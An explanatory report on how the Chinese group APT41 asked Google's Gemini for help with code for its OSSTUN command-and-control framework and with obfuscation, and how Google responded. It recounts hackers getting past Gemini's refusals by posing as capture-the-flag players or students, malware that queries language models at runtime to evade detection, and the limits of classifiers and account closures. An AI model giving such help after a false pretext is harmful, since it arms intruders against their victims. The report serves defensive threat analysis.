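# APT41's use of Google's Gemini for command-and-control code, 2025

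## Who is APT41, and why does it need command-and-control software?

APT41 is a hacking group in China that spies for the Chinese state and also breaks into companies for its own profit. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), which tracks hackers, disclosed that APT41 had asked Google's Gemini chatbot for help with programming. Some of the code was for a command-and-control (C2) framework, the software an attacker uses to send orders to compromised machines and receive data from them. The group called this framework OSSTUN. Google published very little about the episode, so interpreting it depends on what investigators already knew about APT41 and its tools.

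APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", the security industry's term for a skilled group, usually working for a state, that stays in its victims' networks for a long time. Much of the public evidence on APT41 comes from Google or from Mandiant, which Google now owns. Mandiant, then called FireEye, wrote the main study of the group. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons* (2025) lists GTIG and Mandiant Consulting among the company's security teams. The other large source is the US Department of Justice, which charged alleged members in 2020.

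### Espionage and private profit

Mandiant's *APT41, A Dual Espionage and Cyber Crime Operation* traces the group back to 2012, when individual members were attacking video game companies for money. From 2014 they also ran espionage operations. Over seven years the group targeted organisations in 14 countries and Hong Kong.

The group's hacking for money could be very profitable. In one intrusion, the hackers used their access to a game's production systems to create tens of millions of dollars' worth of its virtual currency in under three hours. They spread it over more than 1,000 accounts, most likely to sell on underground markets. They also once tried to hold a game company to ransom, but a typing error stopped the ransomware from running. In their espionage, the hackers took clinical trial data from a biotech company. They also repeatedly sought call records at telecoms companies and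 got into a hotel's reservation system two weeks before senior Chinese officials stayed there on a diplomatic visit, though call records and guest lists are of little use for making money from game currency.

Three pieces of evidence suggest that the same people carried out both the espionage and the for-profit intrusions. Mandiant found an email address that the hackers had used in August 2016 to send a malicious message to a Taiwanese newspaper, and again in June 2018 against a cryptocurrency exchange. In its for-profit intrusions, the group also used malware that otherwise only Chinese espionage groups used. Finally, activity at game companies clustered between 18:00 and 07:00 Chinese time and activity at other targets between 14:00 and 22:00, from which Mandiant inferred that the hackers were moonlighting. The working hours are the weakest evidence, because the figures pool several years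 of observations and the group sometimes compiled its criminal malware during its espionage hours.

Mandiant had high confidence that the hackers worked on behalf of the Chinese state, but only moderate confidence that they were contractors. It thought they were contractors because state employees were unlikely to risk using espionage tools for private gain over many years. It also traced some early activity to a man who had been offering hacking services on Chinese forums since 2009, with advertised hours of 4 p.m. to 6 a.m. Mandiant could not tell whether the authorities protected the group, ignored its hacking for profit or had not noticed it.

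### The US indictments

In September 2020 the US government announced three indictments against seven people, which the U.S. Department of Justice's *Seven International Cyber Defendants, Including “Apt41” Actors, Charged* sets out:

| Defendants | Date of indictment | Counts | Main allegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang Haoran, Tan Dailin (China) | August 2019 | 25 | Hacking technology companies, and hacking game companies to sell digital items |
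| Jiang Lizhi, Qian Chuan, Fu Qiang (China) | August 2020 | 9 | Running the company Chengdu 404 as a racketeering enterprise through computer intrusions |
| Wong Ong Hua, Ling Yang Ching (Malaysia) | August 2020 | 23 | Working with hackers to profit from intrusions at game companies |

The department counted over 100 victims, including software makers, telecoms providers, universities, several governments, and pro-democracy politicians and activists in Hong Kong. CyberScoop's *Chinese hackers used Google Calendar to aid attacks on government entities*, from May 2025, gives the department's count as a larger "hundreds of targets". Malaysian police arrested the two Malaysian defendants. The five Chinese defendants were out of reach in China, and no court has tested the department's allegations against them.

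Chengdu 404 fits Mandiant's guess about contractors fairly well. It was a private company that advertised defensive security services to its clients, according to The China Project's *DOJ sanctions 5 Chinese hackers operating with ‘tacit’ state support* (2020). The charges include computer fraud, racketeering, identity theft and money laundering, but not espionage. The most direct evidence of a tie to the state in the Justice Department's announcement is one defendant's alleged boast to a colleague, described in *Remarks by Deputy Attorney General Jeffrey A. Rosen*, that he was "very close" to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. He expected it to protect him "unless something very big happens". The two men also agreed to avoid targets inside China.

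A boast is weak evidence of whom the group works for. The China Project noted at the time that private firms had tracked the group for years without proving who employed it, in part because so many of its victims made no sense as targets for an intelligence service. Mandiant's "high confidence" is a reasonable judgement based on the pattern of targets and tools, but news reports that call APT41 an arm of the ministry go further than the public evidence supports. The Chinese government denies any connection to hacking groups.

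### Why the group has so many names

Other reports call APT41 Wicked Panda, Brass Typhoon, BARIUM, Winnti or Double Dragon, though these names are not exact synonyms. *APT41* (2019), an entry in the non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of hacking groups, lists the first three as associated names and describes the overlap with BARIUM and Winnti as at least partial.

Around 2013 researchers found a backdoor (a program that gives an attacker continuing access to a machine) which they called Winnti and Mandiant calls HIGHNOON. They thought a single group used it, so each new sighting seemed to be the work of the same people. Mandiant later concluded that several Chinese groups shared the program, along with stolen certificates for signing software. It counted at least 14 Chinese groups using another of APT41's backdoors. An intrusion that uses APT41's malware may therefore be the work of another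 Chinese group, which matters for one of the cases below.

### What a C2 framework does

An attacker who breaks into a machine usually leaves a small program running on it. The attacker rarely knows in advance what the machine holds or what else it can reach, so the program needs instructions. It connects to a server that the attacker controls and checks for commands. It runs any it finds, sends back the results, then waits a while and checks again. The program starts the connection because company networks tend to block connections from outside but let their own machines connect outwards.

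A framework packages the program for the victim's machine, the software that answers it, and a way for the operator to issue orders, so that they can be used repeatedly. Frameworks often include add-on modules for particular jobs. In *APT41 Has Arisen From the DUST*, Stokkel, Gerlings and colleagues (2024) described one of APT41's frameworks, which they named DUSTTRAP. They saw at least 15 plugins for it, including ones that listed files, took screenshots, recorded keystrokes, and looked up the user accounts on a company's network.

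The regular exchange of messages reveals such a program. A defender who notices the messages can block the server's address and look for other machines that contact the server, and governments can sometimes seize the servers. In 2020, the FBI seized hundreds of accounts, servers, domain names and web pages used by APT41, and companies including Google and Microsoft disabled others. The group rebuilds quickly. In one case Mandiant handled, a victim changed its systems to shut the hackers out, and within hours they had registered a new C2 domain, compiled a new variant of their backdoor and installed it on machines in several regions.

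Attackers try to disguise both the messages and the program. To disguise the messages, APT41 has long used "dead drops", ordinary-looking web pages that carry coded instructions for its malware. Mandiant found them on the code-sharing site GitHub, Pastebin and a Microsoft support site. To someone watching the network, an infected computer reading such a page looks much like an employee doing the same.

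Hackers usually disguise the program through obfuscation, which means rewriting its code so that it does the same thing but is harder for analysts and security software to recognise. MITRE records that APT41 has used commercial products for this. Obfuscation mainly delays analysts, who eventually take such programs apart.

### Why write one when others are for sale

APT41 uses ready-made command-and-control frameworks. The best known is Cobalt Strike, a commercial product for security testers, whose Beacon program appears repeatedly in the group's intrusions. It works and saves the group from writing its own, but defenders know it too. Copies of Cobalt Strike carry a number called a watermark, which analysts can compare between incidents, and researchers recognise the watermarks of widely circulated pirated copies.

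A private tool starts out unknown to security software, and its makers can fit it to a particular target or change it quickly. But it takes work to build, and if only one group uses it, finding it identifies the group. Mandiant attributed a series of attacks on Asian game companies in 2018 to APT41 partly because nobody else used the backdoor involved. The group therefore mixes private tools with ones that others also use. It seems to save its more advanced malware for valuable targets, and Mandiant suspected that it rented the ransomware in the failed extortion to avoid having to write its own.

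Mandiant counted close to 150 unique pieces of malware in a single APT41 campaign that lasted almost a year. Anything that speeds up programming would clearly be useful to a group working at this rate, although it had previously worked without a chatbot.

### C2 through Google's own services

Several of APT41's earlier C2 channels ran through Google. In 2018, one of its backdoors fetched commands from a Google document and probably used a page on the gaming site Steam as a fallback. In the campaign that Stokkel and colleagues described, under way since 2023, DUSTTRAP sometimes communicated through a compromised Google Workspace account. That campaign also involved a loader written in C or C++ and a publicly available upload tool written in Go, the languages APT41 later used Gemini for help with.

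The best-documented case is TOUGHPROGRESS, which some researchers call Calendarwalk, according to Malpedia's *TOUGHPROGRESS*. GTIG found it in late October 2024 on a government website that hackers had taken over and were using against other government bodies. Patrick Whitsell of GTIG published the case on 28 May 2025. The malware used Google Calendar for C2, so the only traffic leaving the victim's network went to Google Calendar. SecurityWeek explained that it created a zero-minute calendar event on a preset date and put encrypted data from the victim's machine in the description. The operator put encrypted commands in other events. The malware retrieved the commands, decrypted and ran them, and wrote the results to another event.

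Google attributed the campaign to APT41 "with high confidence", CyberScoop reported. Google developed a way to recognise the attackers' calendars, took them down and shut the Workspace projects behind them. It also added the malicious addresses to the blocklist used to warn web users about dangerous sites. APT41 had already been spreading two other malware families through free web hosting since August 2024, according to *APT41 Recent Activities*, an advisory from IMDA, Singapore's telecoms and media regulator.

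In all these cases the malware itself communicated through a Google service. With Gemini, the people writing the malware were the users.

A more recent case is less firmly attributed to APT41. Check Point Research's *Silver Dragon Targets Organizations in Southeast Asia and Europe* (2026), published in March, describes a group that has been attacking mainly government bodies since at least mid-2024. Silver Dragon uses pirated copies of Cobalt Strike alongside its own backdoor, GearDoor, which receives commands through Google Drive. Each infected machine has a folder there. GearDoor uploads a file to show it is still running, by default every ten minutes, and uses each file's extension to identify the type of command inside. Changes in its list of commands suggest that its developers are still working on it. They also obfuscated its text strings and padded a separate loader with junk code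 to slow analysts down.

Check Point is highly confident that Silver Dragon is Chinese, but says only that it is "likely" to operate under APT41's umbrella. The main evidence for that link is an installation script that follows almost the same sequence of commands as one that Mandiant attributed to APT41 in 2020. A search of public malware collections found no other close match. The remaining evidence is less specific. The Cobalt Strike copies share a watermark, but it belongs to a pirated version that others can use. The decryption method is common among Chinese groups, and the file timestamps indicate only China's time zone. "Likely" seems about right, because these groups share tools freely and the 2020 script had been public for years. Check Point drew no connection between GearDoor and OSSTUN.

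## What did APT41 ask Gemini for, and what did Google leave unsaid?

Google's account of the case takes up two short paragraphs and a small figure in *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, a long report on how hackers use AI that Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) published on 5 November 2025. GTIG wrote that throughout August 2025 it had observed activity associated with APT41 in which the hackers used Gemini for help with C++ and Go code for "multiple tools", including the command-and-control framework OSSTUN. They also asked for help with two publicly available obfuscation libraries.

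### The requests for code

"Throughout August" suggests that the hackers returned to Gemini repeatedly over several weeks, but GTIG did not say how many prompts or accounts they used. The group may also have started before August, when GTIG observed the activity.

Much of the first paragraph is about APT41's history. GTIG noted that the group has attacked a range of desktop and mobile operating systems. It also uses open forums to lure people to sites hosting exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) and to get them to install malicious mobile apps. GTIG did not say the new code was meant for attacks like these. It wrote that the hackers wanted the code to support their campaigns, but did not name any campaign.

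"Technical support" could mean explaining why some code fails to compile, showing how to use a networking library, or writing an entire working component. In the figure, GTIG used the slightly stronger phrase "code development", which still doesn't specify how much of the work the hackers handed over.

GTIG did not name the other tools or indicate their purpose. It also did not make clear whether OSSTUN was written in C++, Go or both. Using both would not be unusual, since developers can write the program for the victim's machine in one language and the server software in another. APT41 had used tools in both languages before, so the choice of languages is little evidence of what Gemini added.

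### What is OSSTUN?

GTIG probably learned the hackers' name for the framework, OSSTUN, from their prompts or from code they pasted in, though it didn't say so. The name is of limited use to other investigators, because the finished program may not contain it, and a security company that found the program in a victim's network would probably invent its own name. Someone may already have catalogued the program under another name without knowing it was OSSTUN.

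GTIG described OSSTUN only as a C2 framework. It did not explain how infected machines would contact the server, what commands they would accept or which operating systems the framework was for. It also did not say whether OSSTUN existed before August or whether the hackers ever finished it. In the same report, GTIG gave more detail about another China-linked hacker, who was developing malware that used the messaging app WeChat for C2.

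APT41 used Gemini while programming, but there is no indication that the resulting software, including OSSTUN, contained any AI. The main news in GTIG's report was malware that queries a language model while it runs. GTIG listed five malware families with various new AI features, and OSSTUN was not among them.

Searches for the name OSSTUN find Google's report and press summaries of it, but no technical analysis or sample. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) discusses APT41 again but does not mention OSSTUN in its text.

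### Was the obfuscation for OSSTUN?

An obfuscation library is ready-made code that a programmer adds to a project to make the finished program harder to read. It might encrypt text inside the program, such as a server's address, so that an analyst who opens the file can't read it until the program runs. It might also scramble the order of the program's steps. Companies use such libraries to stop competitors from copying their software.

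GTIG did not say whether APT41's obfuscation prompts were for its C2 framework, OSSTUN. It described those prompts in a separate sentence that does not mention OSSTUN, and the hackers could have wanted the obfuscation libraries for any of their tools.

The figure also separates the two requests, sorting APT41's use of Gemini by stage of the attack lifecycle, the sequence of steps in an intrusion. GTIG put "technical assistance with an obfuscation library" under "Installation", the stage at which attackers place malware on a victim's machine, and the OSSTUN code under "Command and Control". This is only slight evidence that GTIG saw the obfuscation as separate from the OSSTUN work, because a C2 framework includes a program that the attacker has to install, and GTIG might have filed the obfuscation of that program under "Installation" too.

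The combined reading is plausible because APT41 has good reason to obfuscate any C2 program it writes, but it is still an inference. The figure and the text also differ slightly, as the figure mentions one library and the text mentions two. GTIG named neither library, so readers cannot check what they do or how easily security software recognises their output.

### What GTIG left out

GTIG published none of APT41's prompts or Gemini's answers, though it quoted prompts from other cases in the same report. One hacker, also linked to China, asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a compromised system, and Gemini refused. The hacker then claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag competition, a contest in which players break into practice systems, and Gemini gave useful advice. An Iranian group posed as a student with a university project after Gemini refused its requests.

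In APT41's case, GTIG mentioned neither refusals nor a cover story. Perhaps the questions looked ordinary enough that Gemini answered them. Or Gemini may have refused some of them, and GTIG may have left this out of a very short summary.

GTIG wrote mostly about what the hackers asked for, and much less about what they got. Its wording firmly supports the claim that APT41 asked Gemini for help with OSSTUN. Gemini probably gave some useful help, since the hackers are unlikely to have kept asking for a month if the answers were worthless, and GTIG described the group as "utilizing" Gemini. But GTIG did not say that any code from Gemini ended up in OSSTUN, so nothing Google published supports claims that Gemini wrote the framework.

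GTIG also did not explain how it knew that the users were APT41. It called the activity "associated with" the group and gave no level of confidence, though Google had attributed the Calendar campaign to APT41 with high confidence a few months earlier. As Gemini's operator, Google could presumably see account details, network addresses and any code that users pasted in, and some of this may have matched earlier APT41 operations. SC Media reported that GTIG used its knowledge of APT groups to detect and attribute activity in an earlier study of Gemini misuse, but that general description does not identify the evidence in this case.

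The type of evidence matters because Chinese groups share so much malware. If GTIG recognised APT41 by a piece of code in a prompt, the prompt could have come from another group with the same code. A login from a server that only APT41 had used would be much stronger evidence. Google is better placed than anyone else to make this judgement, but nobody outside the company can check it.

Finally, there is no sample of OSSTUN and no known victim. For the malware with new AI features, GTIG linked to samples on VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service, so other researchers could examine the files. Without a sample of OSSTUN, they can't search old incidents for it, compare it with APT41's earlier frameworks, or tell whether the group ever used it against a real target. In its February 2026 report, GTIG wrote that in the last quarter of 2025 it had come to better understand how the misuse of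 Gemini fed into real operations. That was after the OSSTUN prompts, and GTIG did not give OSSTUN as an example.

GTIG may have withheld these details because publishing successful prompts would help other attackers, and explaining the attribution would show APT41 how it was identified. GTIG did not say whether these were its reasons, and neither would explain why it didn't report whether Gemini refused.

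### Why such requests are hard to judge

Suppose a programmer asks a chatbot to fix a C++ function that connects to a server over an encrypted link and tries again later if the server does not answer. Backup programs, the software that IT staff use to manage employees' laptops, and C2 frameworks all need such a function. The chatbot could not tell from this request which of them it was helping to build.

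GTIG has made much the same point about other cases. It wrote in the November report that the capture-the-flag prompts would have been harmless from a real contestant. In its January 2025 study, as quoted by SC Media, it described Chinese state hackers who wanted help with Impacket, a Python tool for working with network protocols with many legitimate users. GTIG judged the hackers' use malicious because of who they were.

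An even clearer example is HONESTCUE, a malware family that GTIG described in February 2026. It sends Gemini fixed prompts and runs the code it gets back. One prompt is for a short program that downloads a file, saves it in a temporary folder and runs it, which is roughly what many software installers do. GTIG thought it unlikely that anyone would consider the prompt malicious without knowing that malware had sent it.

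Attackers often make requests like these. The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reports that attackers, like other users, most often use language models for research and troubleshooting.

Some of APT41's prompts may have been more incriminating than this. A request for code that records keystrokes or hides from antivirus software would be suspicious from almost anyone, and asking for both remote-control code and obfuscation is more suspicious than asking for only one. But if the prompts were mostly routine, a filter that examined them one at a time would have found little evidence of misuse. Google would have needed to know something about the account or to look at many prompts together.

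Even if Google released the missing prompts, they might look like an ordinary developer's questions and prove very little. The case that this was state hacking depends mainly on attributing the activity to APT41, and Google has explained that part least.

### The comparison with Metasploit and Cobalt Strike

GTIG introduced the APT41 passage by saying that, for skilled hackers, AI tools are a helpful framework, similar to Metasploit or Cobalt Strike. Metasploit is a widely available collection of ready-made exploits and other attack software. It and Cobalt Strike are meant for security testers, but criminals and spies use them too. Both tools save experts a lot of work that they could do themselves.

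GTIG wrote that AI lets less skilled attackers develop sophisticated tools and improve their campaigns, whatever their technical ability or language skills. If that is right, AI saves experts time but gives beginners new abilities.

APT41 clearly belongs among the experts, since it was writing its own backdoors and C2 software years before Gemini existed. The case can therefore at most illustrate the claim about skilled attackers. It is no evidence for the claim about beginners, which GTIG has since argued more strongly. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reported on GTIG's findings that September. Even for experts, GTIG supported the comparison with examples and did not measure how much time anyone saved.

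Comparing Gemini to Cobalt Strike is reasonable, but attackers who use Cobalt Strike all share one product, whereas a chatbot helps each user write something different. For APT41, Gemini is therefore more an aid to building private tools than a substitute for Cobalt Strike.

The other difference favours defenders. Hackers can run a pirated copy of Cobalt Strike on their own machines, where its maker can't see what they do, but Gemini runs on Google's servers. Every question APT41 asked about OSSTUN therefore went to the company that also investigates APT41. The public knows the name OSSTUN only because the hackers accepted or overlooked the risk that Google would see their questions.

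### How the press reported it

News coverage of the case relies on GTIG's report, so it is not independent confirmation. Three accounts show how the details changed in retelling: The Hacker News (2025), iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says*, and ThreatCluster's repost of an article from the security news site BleepingComputer.

| Account | Help with code | Help with obfuscation |
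|---|---|---|
| GTIG | C++ and Go code for multiple tools, including OSSTUN | Prompts about two public libraries, for an unstated purpose |
| The Hacker News | C++ and Go code for multiple tools, including OSSTUN | Mentioned separately, without the libraries |
| iTnews | C++ and Go code for OSSTUN | Left out |
| BleepingComputer, via ThreatCluster | "Enhancing" OSSTUN | Use of libraries to make malware more sophisticated |

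iTnews made the story simpler than it was. A reader would think that APT41 had brought a single project to Gemini, when OSSTUN was only the one tool that GTIG chose to name.

The ThreatCluster version is more misleading because it describes what APT41 asked for as if Gemini had delivered it. The word "enhancing" implies that OSSTUN already existed and that Gemini improved it, but GTIG stated neither. GTIG also wrote only that the hackers asked about obfuscation libraries, not that they used them or that their malware became more sophisticated. The article adds that Google disabled the accounts in every case it identified, which is a stronger claim than any in GTIG's passage on APT41.

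The Hacker News kept closest to GTIG's description of the requests but called APT41 an "Iranian nation-state actor", whereas GTIG described it as backed by China. The label was probably a slip, since the next two groups on the site's list, MuddyWater and APT42, are Iranian, and the names APT41 and APT42 differ by one digit.

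## What did Google do, and did it stop the group?

Google probably closed the accounts that APT41 used in August 2025, though it never said so explicitly. If it did, the group may have soon returned, because later that year Google saw more Gemini activity that it thought was likely APT41's.

### What Google said it did

GTIG opened its November 2025 report by saying that Google's general policy is to disable attackers' accounts and projects, and to use what it learns from them to strengthen Gemini and its classifiers (separate models that screen prompts or answers for signs of misuse). GTIG usually calls the closures "disabling assets", and Google (2026) called them "disabling associated accounts" in a summary of a later report.

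For most of the Gemini users it described, GTIG also stated what Google had done about them:

| Who misused Gemini | Did Gemini refuse anything? | Did Google disable assets? | Did Google strengthen its safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers of PROMPTFLUX, malware that queries Gemini | Not stated | Yes | Yes |
| China-linked hacker posing as a competition player | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MuddyWater (Iran) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
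| Suspected China-linked hacker attacking cloud systems | Not stated | Yes | Yes |
| UNC1069 (North Korea) | Not stated | Yes | Yes |
| UNC4899 (North Korea) | Not stated | Yes | Not stated |
| APT42 (Iran) | Not stated | Yes | Yes |
| APT41 (China) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Influence campaigns | Not stated | Yes | Yes |

GTIG reported refusals in only two of these nine cases, so it means little that the APT41 passage mentions none. But the APT41 case is the only one in which GTIG did not report disabling anything. The claim that Google closed the group's accounts therefore rests on the general policy.

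It would be odd for Google to publicly report that a Chinese state hacking group was using Gemini and leave the group's accounts working. The omission of a statement that Google disabled them may just be an editing slip. GTIG's statements about countermeasures are mostly standard text, and the one on influence campaigns refers to "this actor" although it covers several campaigns.

If Google did close the accounts, nobody outside the company knows when. iTnews pointed out that Google disables accounts after detecting misuse instead of blocking it in real time, which gives hackers time to get useful help. APT41 probably had about a month, since GTIG saw activity throughout August. Google may have been slow to notice the group, or it may have left the accounts open to watch it.

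### What each defence can catch

In May 2026 Google listed its defences against the misuse of Gemini as classifiers, protections within the model and the disabling of malicious accounts.

Gemini's protections include training it to refuse harmful requests. This works best when a request is openly malicious, but Gemini has no reason to refuse a routine programming question. Some hackers got an answer after a refusal by giving a false purpose. Refusals also don't necessarily drive a group away. In February 2026, GTIG described a Chinese group, UNC795, that used Gemini several days a week. Gemini refused to build tools that broke Google's rules, but the group still relied on it heavily for work such as troubleshooting code.

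A classifier provides a second check on prompts. Google Cloud describes the content filters it offers business customers as independent of Gemini, so they may block a request even if its cover story gets past the model. But if a prompt contains no sign of misuse, the classifier has no more evidence to use than Gemini does. Google Cloud also warns customers that motivated attackers may get past the default protections.

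If Google made its classifiers stricter, they would flag many innocent people. As a hypothetical example, suppose one in 100,000 people who ask Gemini about networking code is a state hacker. A classifier that catches every hacker but wrongly flags one in 1,000 ordinary programmers would flag about 100 innocent programmers for every hacker. Google could hardly block them all, so someone would have to look more closely at the flagged users.

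Closing an account can work against ordinary-looking requests because investigators can judge the user as well as the prompts. Google's *Abuse monitoring* sets out the rules for developers who connect their own programs to Gemini. Google keeps their prompts and the answers for 55 days, and staff may review a project that consistently looks suspicious. Staff can warn the user or limit access, and they close accounts only as a last resort.

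Google sees less of what some business customers do. According to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, Google may log prompts to those models if a classifier has already flagged something suspicious. Customers with a master agreement are exempt from this logging by default. A hacker who asked only routine questions through such a service might never trigger it. GTIG did not say which Gemini product APT41 used, and the rules may have been different in August 2025.

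Google has not explained how it identifies hackers among its users. When iTnews asked how it monitors Gemini, a spokesperson listed measures such as removing suspicious links and asking users to confirm actions. Most of these protect users from malicious text that Gemini might read in a web page or an email, and would do little to stop a user who is the attacker.

GTIG wrote in most of the cases it described that the strengthened safeguards would help Gemini refuse to help with "these types of attacks" in future, but it gave no figures on how well they work. It is hard to see what Google could change about APT41's requests, because Gemini would be much less useful to many programmers if it refused to help with encrypted connections in C++.

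### What Google learned from an Iranian group

The Iranian group MuddyWater mistakenly revealed details of its own operation to Google when it asked Gemini for help with a script. According to GTIG, the script received encrypted requests, decrypted them and carried out the commands inside, and it still contained the domain name of the group's C2 server and its encryption key.

GTIG wrote that this helped it disrupt the group's campaign more broadly, but did not explain how. Defenders can use the domain name to block the server and look for other victims. The key may let them decrypt any traffic they have recorded and see what commands the hackers sent or what data they stole.

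Hackers can easily make this mistake, because they usually have to give a chatbot their faulty code to get it fixed, and programmers often leave addresses and passwords in code while testing it.

Prompts can also reveal whom a group is about to attack. In its February report, GTIG described an unidentified group that used Gemini to look for email addresses and account credentials. Shortly afterwards the group targeted all of those accounts in a phishing campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector.

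GTIG did not report finding a server or a key in APT41's prompts. It learned the name OSSTUN, and if the hackers pasted in their code, it may have learned enough to recognise the finished program. This knowledge can soon go out of date, because APT41 quickly replaces its tools and servers, and closing an account may prompt the hackers to do so.

### Did APT41 come back?

In its February report on the last three months of 2025, GTIG described Gemini activity "likely associated with" APT41. The hackers used Gemini to troubleshoot code, translate code between programming languages and pull together technical information. Several times they gave it an open-source tool's README, the page where developers explain what their software does, and asked it to explain the tool and give examples of how to use it.

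TechNadu's *State-Backed Hackers Use Gemini AI for Cyberattacks Aimed at Cyber Espionage* adds that the group tried to debug exploit code. This detail is not in GTIG's text but may come from the figure beside it.

This time GTIG said Google had disabled the assets tied to the activity. It also said the activity had triggered Gemini's safety responses and that the hackers had made security mistakes. But that second statement covers several groups together and closely follows GTIG's wording about MuddyWater in November, so it is weak evidence that Gemini refused any of APT41's requests.

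Google has not published enough to establish the obvious explanation, that APT41 opened new accounts after Google closed its old ones. The later users may have been another Chinese group, since GTIG called the link to APT41 only likely. Some of the later activity may also have come from the August accounts, if Google was slow to close them. And APT41 could have had other accounts all along that Google had not yet found.

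The Iranian group APT42 is a clearer example of a group coming back. GTIG reported in November that it had disabled APT42's accounts, and in February that the group was using Gemini to research targets and develop malware. It attributed the activity to APT42 without qualification in both reports. Some of the later activity could date from October, before GTIG announced the closures, but it seems more likely that the group regained access. Closing accounts probably disrupts a determined state group only temporarily.

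### Replacement accounts

In May 2026 GTIG reported that some China-linked groups had been trying to obtain AI accounts in bulk, which would make losing any one account matter much less. One of these groups used accounts with several AI companies, including Google. GTIG did not name APT41 as one of these groups.

Using many accounts also makes a group harder to detect. If a group spreads its questions over 50 accounts, each account shows only a small part of the project and looks more like an ordinary developer's. GTIG suggested that AI companies check network data for signs that many accounts are being used through a shared service.

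Hackers can also use another company's model. According to SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026), researchers at the security company Hunt.io found Chinese hackers using both Anthropic's Claude Code and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. If Anthropic had closed the hackers' accounts, they could still have used DeepSeek's model.

Some hackers may no longer need an account. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reported that GTIG had seen suspected China-linked activity involving open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The hackers ran them inside cloud systems they had broken into, where commercial AI companies could not monitor the prompts. Ticong's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds* (2026) noted that the victims also supplied the computing power.

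### The case for closing accounts

Closing accounts still forces hackers to spend time and money on replacements, and each new account gives Google another chance to notice them. Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, reported GTIG's finding that average underground prices for AI account credentials had more than doubled in 2026. GTIG linked the rise to growing demand, so it is not evidence that closures are pushing up prices, and a state-backed group can presumably afford to pay.

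Closing an account also interrupts the hackers' work, because they may lose their earlier conversations and have to explain their project to Gemini again. If they paste in the same code, Google may recognise it. Mentioning OSSTUN to Gemini again would very likely attract attention, although APT41 could easily rename the framework.

The main argument for waiting to close an account is that Google can learn more while it stays open. MuddyWater's script was useful to investigators because the group was still using Gemini. But Gemini may be helping the hackers while Google watches. GTIG has not explained how it decides when to stop watching.

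Closing accounts does much more damage when an attack runs through them. *Exposing the Undercurrent* (2026), by Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), describes how Google acted in February 2026 against UNC2814, a suspected Chinese group that sent commands to its malware through Google Sheets. Google shut down the group's accounts and cloud projects, which cut off the group's access to machines infected with that malware. GTIG had confirmed 53 victims in 42 countries. It expected the group to work hard to rebuild but thought this would not be easy.

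In its May report, GTIG described UNC2814 asking Gemini for help finding flaws in router software. GTIG did not make clear whether this happened before or after the shutdown.

Closing APT41's Gemini accounts could not have had the same effect as shutting down UNC2814's spreadsheets, because any copy of OSSTUN already installed on a victim's machine would have kept working without the accounts.

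## What does the case show about how state hackers use chatbots?

APT41 appears to have used Gemini to do familiar work faster. It got help with C++ and Go code for a C2 framework, and it had been building such software for years. GTIG calls this kind of use a productivity gain and distinguishes it from a newer kind, in which AI gives attackers capabilities they did not have or had not shown without it. The importance of this gain depends on how much speed helps a group that is already skilled, and on whether help with programming leads to more automated attacks.

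### The January 2025 baseline

GTIG's starting point was Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, published in January 2025. A Google spokesperson told TechTarget that the research covered 2024. GTIG found that more than 40 state-sponsored groups from Iran, China, North Korea, Russia and at least 16 other countries were using Gemini, according to SC Media's *Google reveals Gemini AI use by more than 40 state-sponsored APTs*. Groups based in China and Iran used it most, according to Computer Weekly's *How government hackers are trying to exploit Google Gemini AI*.

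These groups used Gemini at every stage of the attack lifecycle, but GTIG saw only productivity gains. Fortune (2025) reported that GTIG did not see state hackers using AI to discover new software flaws or invent new kinds of attack. The hackers' attempts to bypass Gemini's safety features were basic and relied on publicly available prompts. Some asked for help attacking Google's own products, such as by phishing Gmail users, but Google said they were unsuccessful.

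SC Media noted that the findings were consistent with a 2024 report by Microsoft and OpenAI, which also covered Chinese groups. This agreement gives the findings some support, because OpenAI runs a different chatbot with different users. But a count of groups measures how widely hackers had adopted Gemini, and is little evidence of how much it helped them.

### What was new in November 2025

In the November 2025 report that disclosed the APT41 case, GTIG wrote that attackers were no longer using AI "just for productivity gains" and had begun to deploy novel AI-enabled malware in active operations. Its main examples were PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL, which query a language model while they run.

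PROMPTFLUX prompts Gemini to rewrite the malware's code so that antivirus software will not recognise it. One version included an instruction to rewrite the whole program every hour. The malware was still experimental. In the samples GTIG examined, the developer had switched off its self-update function, and it had no means of breaking into a victim's machine or network. GTIG did not link it to any known group, though the file names resembled those that criminals use.

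PROMPTSTEAL is better evidence of a change, because the Russian state group APT28 used it against Ukraine. It is disguised as an image generator. In the background, it prompts an openly available model, Qwen2.5-Coder, for Windows commands that collect details about the computer and copy the victim's documents. It runs whatever commands the model returns and sends the results to the hackers.

Ordinary malware can do all of this with commands that its author wrote in advance. PROMPTSTEAL's new design might help it avoid detection, since the commands are not in the file for antivirus software to find. But the malware depends on an outside service and probably on stolen access keys, and it could fail if the model returns a bad command.

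Google described the change more strongly in some places than in others. Sandra Joyce, the vice-president in charge of GTIG, wrote for Google Cloud that attackers were "experimenting with" deploying this malware, which seems closer to the evidence than the stronger descriptions. GTIG had seen three of its five malware families in real operations, but one of those, FRUITSHELL, only carried text meant to get it past AI-based security tools.

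The APT41 passage comes much later in the report, in a part on the "continued" use of AI across the attack lifecycle. GTIG used the phrase "technical support" for both the 2024 baseline of AI use and what APT41 wanted. For several other groups, GTIG said outright that the activity resembled the productivity gains it had found in January. It did not say so about APT41, but its wording leaves little doubt that the case belongs in the same category.

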